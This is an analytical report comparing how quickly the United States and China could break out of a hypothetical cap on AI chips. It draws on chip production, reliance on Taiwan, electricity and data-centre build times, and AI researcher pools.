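Huawei's 2026 output averages about 73,000 H100e a month, so supplying a covert project with 100,000 H100e would take just under six weeks. Adding the other Chinese designers' output would cut that to less than five weeks. With only Chinese memory, Huawei would make about 42,000 H100e a month and need about ten weeks. With only Chinese HBM, it would make 10,000 a month and need ten months.

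Which of these applies depends partly on whether the 950PR can train large models. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a user, when the model reads the prompt. But its memory is about as fast as the older 910B's, and there is some evidence that Chinese developers have trained a large model on chips of that class. The 950PR could probably train large models too, though less efficiently.

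Huawei would need almost 14 years at its 2026 rate to close the American lead of about 12 million H100e, even if the United States added no more chips.

New production can still shorten a breakout, because new chips have no existing users to displace. In the earlier example, China assigned 200,000 H100e to a run of 10^27 FLOP and needed 60 days of preparation and 145 days of training. If it also sent every new Huawei chip to the project from the day of the decision, it would have 344,000 H100e by the start of training, and more would arrive every day. Training would then take 68 days, and the whole breakout would take 128 days instead of 205.

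If the United States did the same with all of Nvidia's output, its breakout would take about 65 days instead of 81. China's lag behind the United States would fall from 124 days to 63. Both figures are optimistic because they assume each new chip joins the run immediately and reaches 40 percent of its rated speed.

### Frozen production and stockpiled parts

A cap that froze AI chip production would stop this flow in both countries, and the United States would give up far more output. A country that broke the freeze would also have to wait for its first chips. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. Including that wait, Huawei would need about six and a half months to make 100,000 H100e if its suppliers could immediately return to their 2026 pace.

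They might come close to that, because a freeze on AI chips alone would leave much of the industry running. SMIC could keep making phone processors on similar production lines, and CXMT could keep making ordinary memory. Huawei could also keep developing LogicFolding, its method of stacking processors vertically, which it plans to use in several generations of phones before first using it in an Ascend chip in 2030.

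Stockpiled parts would remove most of the five-month wait. To get 100,000 H100e, Huawei needs about 127,000 working 910Cs. If 80 percent of packages work, it has to assemble about 160,000, using 320,000 processor dies and 1.3 million HBM stacks. China stockpiled ten times that many stacks before the US controls took effect. Samsung shipped more than five times that 1.3 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline, so a cap with a similar delay between signature and enforcement would give both sides a strong incentive to hoard.

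China may already have spare processors that lack only the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needed to make finished AI chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to finish 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but thought it could have made 1,175,000 with enough HBM. A limit that counted only finished AI chips would miss any such spare processors, and one large delivery of HBM could make them usable.

### Training on Chinese chips

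A reserve of Ascend chips is useful for a breakout only if Chinese developers can train advanced models on them. Until recently they rarely tried. Epoch AI found that developers used Western hardware to train over 90 percent of the 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024.

The record since then is unclear because companies disclose so little. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) checked the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For more than 40 percent, it found no sign of which chips the developer had used. Zhipu AI was the only notable lab whose documentation reported training on Ascend.

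DeepSeek, the most closely watched case, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Press reports said that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of its V4 model's training. V4 was released in preview in April 2026. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) concludes that the 16,000 Huawei chips DeepSeek's founder described could handle much of the fine-tuning. There is no good evidence that they did the pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage.

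Fine-tuning on Ascend seems to work. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that the team adjusted all of the model's parameters on a cluster of about 1,000 910Cs. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, about half of Epoch's estimate for Huawei's 2026 production of that chip. But *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the company intends to use the chips to run models and has no current plans to train on them.

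The strongest evidence for full-scale training comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham checked whether this was plausible. LongCat uses only about 48 billion of its parameters at a time, so training it on 35 trillion units of text took around 10^25 FLOP. Meituan's description of the memory suggests chips like Huawei's older 910B, and 50,000 of those would have taken about 33 days. Meituan said the run finished without going back to an earlier saved version. LongCat is competent but well behind the leading models. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be a hundred times larger than LongCat's.

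Cunningham also estimated that a cluster of 50,000 Chinese 950DT chips would take about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, to train a model on the scale of Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models (about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP). The same number of Nvidia's GB300 chips could theoretically finish in five days. The difference in training time is larger than the roughly fivefold difference in raw computing power, partly because one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

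Huawei's chips also require extra software work. The company has had to send engineers to Baidu, Tencent and others to get their training code working with its programming tools, called CANN. The tools may improve as more developers find and report problems, but the community is still small. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had 5,270 monthly active developers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It had also shipped more than 1,000 of its linked systems to over 370 customers, so a government that wanted to build one huge Ascend cluster from chips already sold would have to collect them from many owners.

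Cunningham's central estimate implies that a 950DT achieves about 22 percent of its rated 16-bit speed in a large run, after accounting for failures and restarts. At that efficiency, the training phase that took 68 days with new Huawei chips would take about 110 days.

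## How far does reliance on Taiwan limit the United States?

Nearly every American AI chip passes through Taiwan. How much this limits the United States depends on whether a breakout needs new chips. If Taiwan's exports stopped, a breakout using chips already installed in American data centres could go ahead almost normally. A breakout that needed new chips could stall, because American factories can make AI processors but can't yet turn large numbers of them into finished chips.

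### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips in California but owns no chip factories. Like AMD, Google and Amazon, it sends its designs to TSMC, which prints the processors on silicon wafers. The manufacturing processes belong to the 3- to 5-nanometre generations, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron, an American company that has made its HBM mostly in Asia. TSMC then places processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a packaging method called CoWoS. Other companies build the finished chips into servers, often in Taiwan or Mexico, and ship them to American data centres.

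Shortages of packaging and memory have each limited the American supply of AI chips in the last two years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Memory then ran short, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Processors were less of a problem, because the four designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers and could outbid phone makers for more. That may be changing, as TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has named the company's own wafer supply as the bottleneck (quoted in CNAS, 2026).

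### What American factories can make

TSMC's first factory in Arizona makes 4-nanometre chips. Nvidia announced in *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* (October 2025) that its Blackwell processors had reached volume production there. Apple is also a customer, and AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) describes its order.

Public figures for the factory's capacity are poor. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* gives an initial 10,000 wafers a month and a plan for 30,000, while TSMC mentions only "tens of thousands" for the site. The Apple order suggests the 10,000 figure is out of date. A wafer holds about 600 phone processors, so making 100 million a year would take about 14,000 wafers a month.

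Even 10,000 wafers a month would be a lot of computing power if TSMC used them all for Blackwell. A wafer has room for about 60 of the processor dies, and each chip needs two. If 80 percent of the dies work, and each chip is worth 2.5 H100e:

> 10,000 wafers × 60 dies × 0.8 ÷ 2 × 2.5 H100e = 600,000 H100e a month

That is about eight times Huawei's average monthly output in 2026. But the processors would still need packaging and memory. Zuhair points out in *NVIDIA's First Arizona-Made Blackwell Wafer Exposes a Hidden Weakness* that Nvidia still relied on plants abroad for packaging when it celebrated its first Arizona wafer. TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona, with production by 2028. TrendForce reports that Amkor, an American packaging company, will do the final step, mounting the assembled chip on its base. TSMC and Amkor signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026, according to Semicon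 Leaders Asia's *TSMC and Amkor Forge Decade-Long Partnership to Strengthen US Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2026). At eight memory stacks per chip, those 10,000 wafers would also need about 1.9 million stacks a month, and most would have to come from South Korea.

Intel is the main domestic alternative. It makes advanced processors in Arizona and packages chips in New Mexico, but Nvidia would have to redesign a processor for Intel's manufacturing process, which usually takes more than a year.

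TSMC is expanding quickly by industry standards. *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James, 2026) puts its total American commitment at $265 billion. The table combines details from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026) and *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Tom's Hardware).

| Arizona factory | Process | Status |
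|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Increasing production |
| Second | 3 nm | Volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2 nm and A16 | Early construction |
| Fifth | A14 planned for its campus | TSMC broke ground on 4 December 2026; no production date |

The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Taiwan has called a shift of that size impossible. The new factories will also import many of their supplies, some from China. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials come from China, and that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths they need. AEI's *No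 Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that American self-sufficiency is unrealistic and recommends mineral reserves and backup suppliers instead.

### Breakouts with and without new chips

In the earlier example, each government assigned a tenth of its chip stock to one training run and spent 60 days preparing. The table adds new production to that example and shows what the United States would lose if Taiwan's exports stopped on the day of the decision.

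| Training run | US, with all of Nvidia's output | US, with no new chips | China, with all of Huawei's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 65 days | 81 days | 128 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 104 days | 267 days | 428 days |

Losing Taiwan would delay the United States by 16 days on the smaller run and 163 days on the larger one, where China's lag would shrink from 324 days to 161. The United States could make up most of the delay by taking more chips from their current users. If it used 30 percent of its installed stock instead of 10, it would finish the larger run in 129 days.

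A low limit on chip stocks would remove that option. Suppose each country may keep only 100,000 H100e and uses them all for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. If both could immediately add chips at their 2026 rates, the run would take the United States 29 days and China 119. Without Taiwan, the United States would need 289 days, so China would finish 170 days earlier. American reliance on Taiwan therefore matters far more under a strict cap on chip stocks than under a cap that only limits training runs.

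### How long the installed stock would keep the lead

If the supply of new chips stopped, the American stock would slowly wear out while Chinese factories kept adding to China's. Chinese companies make about 1.1 million H100e a year, counting Huawei's smaller competitors. Suppose that a fifth of each country's chips fail or become too costly to run each year:

> next year's stock = 0.8 × this year's stock + new chips

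Starting from about 14 million H100e in the United States and 2 million in China, the end-2025 figures, China would catch up in a little over five years. Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

| Assumption | Years until the stocks are equal |
|---|---|
| No chips wear out; Chinese output stays constant | 11 |
| A fifth wear out each year; Chinese output stays constant | 5 |
| The same, but both stocks double before supply stops | 7.5 |
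| A fifth wear out each year; Chinese output doubles every year | 3 |

The three-year case is probably too fast. It requires Chinese factories to make 4.4 million H100e in the third year, but Epoch expects Huawei to make just under 1 million in 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM. The American stock of AI chips has also grown a lot since the end of 2025, so five years or more seems a reasonable guess.

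But the lead would become much less useful before it disappeared. If Chinese output stayed constant, the United States would have 7.2 million H100e after three years and China 3.7 million, reducing the American advantage from 7:1 to about 2:1.

### Why China is more exposed overall

These calculations seem to conflict with an October 2026 study by Daniel Carey for Epoch AI, which estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Carey traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and modelled both a shock to Taiwan and a decoupling of supply chains.

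The tables are useful because much of an economy's dependence on chips is indirect. If a carmaker buys $1 worth of chips and $10 worth of electronic parts, and chips make up a fifth of the value of those parts, the car depends on $3 worth of chips. The standard calculation repeats this for every supplier, and for the suppliers' suppliers:

> x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here d is what final customers buy, A holds the inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, x is the total production required, and I is the identity matrix. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* applies this kind of analysis to data that separate chipmaking from the rest of the electronics industry. The method usually assumes that producers can't substitute one input for another, which is more realistic over months than over years.

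China's exposure makes sense because it builds so many phones, computers, cars and appliances, which need enormous numbers of ordinary chips. The 2.7 figure therefore doesn't measure the ability to train AI. A Taiwan shock could damage China's economy more and still cut off nearly all new American AI chips, while Huawei's suppliers in China kept working. RAND's exercise on a Taiwan crisis, *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, found that there were generally no good options for responding without prior investment in alternative factories.

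### A blockade or a war

A blockade would stop shipments but might leave the factories intact. They could still have to shut down, because Taiwan imports almost all its fuel. The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its site Vision of Humanity, estimates that a blockade would cost the world $2.7 trillion, with China and Taiwan together losing $1.6 trillion.

A war would be much worse, and the factories might never reopen. Insurance Journal (2026) republished estimates by Bloomberg Economics that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year. Output would fall by 11 percent in China, 6.6 percent in the United States and 23 percent in South Korea. The Korean figure matters for AI because the United States could lose its main source of memory as well as TSMC. (These estimates include damage to trade and finance, so they can't be compared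 directly with Epoch's 2.7.)

China's breakout would slow too, because it would lose the Nvidia chips it imports or smuggles, which also come from TSMC. IFP (2026) estimated that a January 2026 change in American rules could permit the legal sale of up to one million chips. If China also lost its foreign memory, its breakout would take 145 days for the run of 10^27 FLOP and 534 days for 10^28, compared with 81 and 267 in the United States. Sanctions on spare parts and chemicals for SMIC could lengthen both Chinese times. Capturing TSMC's factories probably wouldn't help China for a long time, since they depend on Dutch machines, imported materials and Taiwanese engineers.

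People have long hoped that this mutual dependence would deter an attack, an idea known as the silicon shield. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) considers whether ASML's lithography machines could have the same effect. But Lawfare warns that American export controls may be weakening the shield, because China has less to lose from a disruption if it can't buy Taiwan's best chips. In *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng raises a related concern that China could stop depending on Taiwan's factories well before the United States does.

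A strict cap on chip stocks could add to that danger. If the United States had given up most of its installed chips, a blockade would remove its fastest way of responding to a Chinese breakout, so China would have more reason to attempt a blockade and a breakout together. A war could also begin for reasons unrelated to AI, as the forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues. The cap would then have to survive a sudden change in both countries' breakout times, even though neither had planned to violate it.

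### Why other countries would have to take part

The United States and China could limit chip stocks and training runs on their own territory, but a limit on production would mostly apply to factories in other countries. ORF's *The Global Microchip Conflict* describes a supply chain in which no country is strong at every stage. Taiwan leads in advanced fabrication, Europe in lithography, and Japan supplies many of the materials.

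Taiwan and South Korea would matter most at first. Like SMIC, TSMC could keep its factories busy with phone processors under a cap and switch back to AI chips quickly if the cap collapsed. A limit on HBM and advanced packaging would need South Korea's cooperation, but it would be harder to get around because almost all of both goes into AI chips.

The Netherlands and Japan would matter more over several years. If their companies kept selling machines and materials freely, someone could build new factories in a country outside the agreement. Withholding parts and servicing would also slow a country that tried to restart production.

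None of these governments would readily give up the business. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia, excluding state-owned firms, and the four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025. Taiwan's status is another obstacle, because China would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", which offers one precedent. It could also follow the limits without signing, through its own export rules and commitments by TSMC.

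China would have a strong interest in getting Taiwan to comply, because TSMC is America's quickest route to new AI chips. Other countries have less control over Chinese chip production. They could withhold machines and materials, but SMIC, CXMT and Huawei's packaging suppliers operate inside China and could keep producing for some time with the equipment they already have.

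## Which country could power and house a breakout sooner?

New chips add nothing to a breakout until they are in a building with enough power and cooling. China has more spare electricity than the United States and connects new buildings to the grid faster, but the fastest data centre construction on record is American. All the AI chips that Chinese companies make in a year would need only about 3 to 5 gigawatts (GW), and China adds more generating capacity than that in a week. Electricity is therefore unlikely to decide which country breaks out first unless China gets many more chips.

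### When electricity matters

A government could switch installed chips from serving users to training without moving them. Power consumption would rise a little, since Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average and a training run would keep them busier. But their owners built them for the full load, so neither country would need a new power plant in the earlier example, where each assigned a tenth of its chips to a run of 10^27 FLOP.

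Electricity matters much more when chips have to go into a new building, whether they come from a factory, from storage or from scattered sites. If China put its 200,000 H100e in one place using Huawei chips, they would need about 420 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads would add 20 to 50 percent. The American share, 1.4 million H100e, would need about 1,200 MW on recent Nvidia chips. That exceeds the 1,037 MW that the largest operating AI data centre, in New Carlisle, Indiana, had in November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

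Either country could split its training run across several sites instead of concentrating its chips at one. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises a study by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. They expect developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before resorting to this.

### The two power supplies

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026). The table also lists capacity additions from the South China Morning Post, installed capacity from fincom's *Power Divide* and reserve margins from Fortune (2025). A reserve margin is the capacity a grid has beyond its peak demand.

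| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, 2025 | 1,210 GW | 500 GW |
| Capacity added in 2025 | 445 GW in 11 months | 64 GW projected for the year |
| Installed capacity | about 3,900 GW | about 1,500 GW |
| Reserve margin | 80–100 percent | about 15 percent |

The gap in capacity additions overstates China's advantage in powering data centres, which run day and night, because wind and solar farms produce well below their rated capacity most of the time. China plans to add 1,500 GW from 2026 to 2030, two-thirds of it from renewables, which is a slower annual pace than in 2025.

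The reserve margins may not be comparable either. American grid operators count wind and solar at a fraction of their rated capacity when they calculate reserves. If the Chinese figure counts them in full, part of the gap comes from that difference in method. Installed capacity is about three times average use in both countries, which doesn't suggest a huge difference in spare capacity.

Even so, China probably has plenty of spare power. Goldman Sachs expects it to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, triple what all the world's data centres will need, according to Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025). Even if only a fifth of that were usable, it could run about 30 million H100e of Huawei chips, 15 times China's stock at the end of 2025. AI demand is also a manageable share of the US grid. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*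 projects that US AI data centres will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW is about 5 percent of average US generation.

The United States mainly struggles to get power to the data centre. Some US utilities tell data centres to expect to wait years for a connection, while connection is "a non-issue in China", says the consultant David Fishman in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*. Fishman is also the source of the Chinese reserve margin, so much of the case for China's advantage relies on one person. Fortune (2026) reports a prediction that 50 to 60 percent of US data centre projects will be delayed. Some customers may have to accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) also attributes delays to environmental reviews and local politics.

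The International Energy Agency estimates that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some of them from China, so Beijing could worsen the delays during a breakout.

American companies have got around the queue for grid connections by generating their own power. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 1.3 GW of generating capacity, mostly from gas turbines and batteries, and no grid supply. SpaceX installed the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because permits were faster to get there. In an emergency, a government might be able to waive such permits.

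*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that US grids could also supply another 76 GW if data centres accepted interruptible power and cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent at peak times. That cut is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. The extra power would be more than three times what all American AI chips needed at the end of 2025. Ostrovsky cautions that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy, but thinks US supply will probably keep up with demand because operators who can pay for the chips can usually pay for the power.

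### How long a data centre takes to build

The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site would take 12 months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). The first is presumably the 140 MW data centre that xAI brought online in 122 days. Finke uses these figures to recommend that countries give four months' notice before withdrawing from a treaty. This notice period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the treaty that gets enough chips to match the permitted training runs and starts building.

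The 12-month plan deserves some suspicion. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that Colossus 2 had taken six months to reach 200 MW and that a gigawatt was possible three months later. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first working chips to October 2025, almost eight months after land clearing began, and reports that the site needed another eight months to reach 946 MW. The project also started with an existing building. Other gigawatt sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt (2026).

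Huawei has been slower. Its buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to full operation, and Epoch AI puts a similar building at Wuhu, in eastern China, at 550 days. This is weak evidence about how fast China could build in a hurry, because Huawei had little reason to finish a building before it had chips to put inside. Tom's Hardware concludes that China can build a 1 GW shell much faster than it can make the chips to fill it.

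China may not need to build much. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* describes how competition between local governments left many data centres idle, and empty halls with power would be useful in a breakout. But many of them probably lack the cooling for modern AI servers, which are more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. Cottier and Bye found buildings at Horinger that look almost identical to the AI ones but have far fewer cooling towers.

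Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between the completion of a data center's roof and the start of operation, for fitting out the interior and installing and connecting the servers. If both countries needed 150 days of preparation in the earlier example instead of 60, the United States would finish its run of 10^27 FLOP after 171 days and China after 295. China would still be 124 days behind, but each government would have an extra three months to notice the other's breakout. A cap that kept surplus chips in storage, away from powered buildings, could provide that time.

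### How much more power Chinese chips need

Horinger uses 170 MW of IT power for 81,000 H100e, or 2.1 kilowatts (kW) each. The world average looks much lower. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of over 15 million H100e and over 10 GW, or about 0.7 kW each.

Horinger's power requirement is 1.5 to 2 times the world average, not three times, because the 10 GW behind the world average appears to include only the rated power of the chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and everything else, which raises the world average to about 1.7 kW. Horinger needs 2.5 to 3.2 kW with cooling included.

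Individual sites allow a better comparison because Epoch AI estimates IT power for all of them. The table uses Epoch's Colossus 2 page and its *AI data centers updates*.

| Site | IT power | H100e | kW per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, US | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.8 |
| Colossus 2, US | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| New Carlisle, US | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.3 |
| Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |
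| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab, China | 118 MW | 48,000 | 2.5 |
| Wuhu, China | 197 MW | 53,000 | 3.7 |

Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2. (Wuhu is partly a special case. About half of its chips are Nvidia H20s, which have little arithmetic power.)

The Horinger ratio is an estimate based on other estimates. Dividing 170 MW by the low and high ends of Cottier and Bye's range for the site's computing capacity gives 1.2 to 4.7 kW per H100e. That range probably exaggerates the uncertainty, because they estimated chips from power, so an error in the power figure would carry over to the capacity figure. The ratio then depends mainly on how much power they assumed for each chip, which can be checked against the specifications of complete systems. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 559 kW to run 384 of its 910C chips, while Nvidia's 72-chip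 system uses 145 kW. That is 1.9 kW per H100e for Huawei and 0.8 for Nvidia, a ratio of 2.4.

China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, but Huawei's chips need about 2.4 times as much electricity as American chips to do the same computing. If both countries gave the same share of their electricity to AI and used chips like these, they would have roughly equal computing power. China would still have more new and spare generating capacity.

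SemiAnalysis considers this a sensible tradeoff for Huawei because, when power is abundant, a designer can link many more chips and worry less about efficiency. But the tradeoff may get worse, since Epoch's projection for the next building at Horinger, which would use the newer Ascend 950DT, implies about 3.6 kW per H100e.

The electricity bill hardly matters, because it is small next to the cost of building a data centre. China Daily (2026) gives a price of about 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour for Chinese data centres, a third of the American price. In the example, China's run would use about 1,900 gigawatt-hours of electricity, costing about $57 million, and the American run would use about 770, costing about $69 million. Colossus 2 cost about $36 billion to build.

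### Could a power shortage let China overtake?

OpenAI has warned that the United States can't keep its lead in AI while an "electron gap" with China persists. Elon Musk predicts that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity. Chinese state media also like this argument, and *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) suggests that electricity may be one of the biggest deciding factors. OpenAI and Musk want permission to build power supplies faster, so they have a reason to stress the danger.

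Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* that chips are China's bottleneck for now, and that the country's electricity could become critical if it gets more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's chip shortage to become more acute.

The second view is much stronger on present numbers. Chinese companies make about 1.1 million H100e a year, almost exactly the capacity of Colossus 2. A power shortage would slow the United States to China's pace only if it kept the country from starting up more than one site of that size a year. Beijing is drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion on AI data centres over five years. At Horinger's cost per H100e, that would buy 3.7 million H100e, which would need only about 8 GW of IT power. The three American sites in the table already have 2.9 million H100e.

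The next table shows what would happen if power did limit the United States, assuming 1.1 kW per H100e, including cooling. In the last column, each country again starts from an equal cap of 100,000 H100e and adds new chips to a training run of 10^27 FLOP. China would need about 110 days to finish that run if it added the output of all its chipmakers.

| New US power for AI in a year | H100e it could run | Multiple of China's 2026 output | US training time |
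|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 GW | 1.1 million | 1 | 110 days |
| 5 GW | 4.5 million | 4 | 61 days |
| 10 GW | 9 million | 8 | 44 days |
| 20 GW | 18 million | 16 | 32 days |

The last row is close to what the United States would need for its likely share of Nvidia's 2026 output. If delays left half of those chips without power, the United States would still add 9 million H100e. The answer therefore changes from the United States to China once China can get about 9 million H100e a year, eight times what it makes now.

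Imports alone probably wouldn't put China ahead. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a case in which the United States exports 3 million Nvidia H200s, each equivalent to about one H100e, to China in a year. China's supply would rise to about 4 million H100e, which would put it ahead only if the United States were adding less than 5 GW. But in Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei alone makes 12 to 18 million H100e. If American companies were still struggling to add 10 GW a year by then, the warnings about electricity would be right. China's power supply wouldn't become the limit until the country had roughly 80 to 150 million H100e.

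These training times also assume that powered space is available as soon as each chip arrives. A data centre ordered on the day of the decision would add no capacity for at least four months, and every American run in the table would be over by then. The speed of a breakout therefore depends on how much powered space is already empty. A cap that removed chips but left the data centres intact would leave the United States with plenty of this space. If the cap also dismantled the power supplies, the United States would lose more of its speed than China, because a month of Nvidia's output needs about 2 GW and a month of Huawei's needs 0.2 to 0.4 GW.

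## How do the two countries compare in researchers, and in what they get from each chip?

China educates more of the world's leading AI researchers than any other country, but many of them work for American companies and universities. Chinese laboratories also train good models with surprisingly little computing power, but mostly through methods that American laboratories can use too, so efficiency makes up for only part of China's chip shortage. In late 2026, the best downloadable Chinese models are roughly three to ten months behind the best public American ones, depending on the measure.

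### Where the researchers are

China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, although 47 percent of them are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. Most of these researchers have never trained a large model, so the total is a poor guide to breakout capacity. Studies of top researchers usually look at people with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports two such samples, which use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough proxy for nationality.

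| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| From China | 29% | nearly 50% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

By 2025 Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation among NeurIPS authors and Google was second, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Such counts probably understate American research strength, because the leading American labs publish little about how they train their best models.

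Those laboratories depend heavily on Chinese talent. KrASIA cites a finding that 38 percent of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities, up from 27 percent in the 2019 sample. Seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were born in China (Metz and Tan, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, 2025). Immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of 42 leading American AI companies, and eight of those founders came from China (Axios, *Immigrant founders are the norm in key U.S. AI firms*, 2025).

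Most of the Chinese researchers who reached the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 who worked there in 2019 and found that 87 still did six years later, while ten had moved to China and three elsewhere. But a few returns can matter a lot. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The study leaves out people who never came, and the 2022 sample suggests that more of the best Chinese students now stay at home.

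### People who have trained frontier models

A breakout would need a much smaller group of people who have kept a training run going on tens of thousands of chips and know what to do when it fails. Nobody has published a count of them for either country. The best evidence about one such team comes from DeepSeek, because its papers list their authors. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart analysed DeepSeek's seven main papers for the Hoover Institution in June 2026 and found 356 researchers, 31 of whom appear on every paper.

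More than half of DeepSeek's researchers with known affiliations (145 of 271) have spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Only ten of the 31 core members have done so, so foreign experience may be more common among them. Eighty of the 356 researchers have worked or studied in the United States, and most of them are now in China. The length of their stay didn't predict whether they returned to China.

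A single national project probably wouldn't lack capable staff in either country. Moonshot, Zhipu and Meituan have each trained a large model, so the Chinese government could draw on several experienced teams, though it would have less experience available at the largest scales. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would use about 40 times as much compute as Kimi K3's, and problems that are rare on 50,000 chips can become constant on many more.

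### What a breakout would do to mixed teams

A US government attempting a breakout would have to decide whether its foreign researchers could take part. It came close to making that decision in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two best models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around one model's safeguards, and disabled both models for every customer to comply. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos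 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The same rule in a secret national project would remove many of the people who know how to run one. In the 2019 sample, only 31 percent of researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in the United States. Excluding the rest would rule out more than two-thirds of the candidates, although the true loss would be smaller because many of them have since become citizens. A secret project can still employ foreigners, as the Manhattan Project did with many recent refugees. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, recommend vetting researchers according to risk instead, so that American laboratories can keep hiring abroad.

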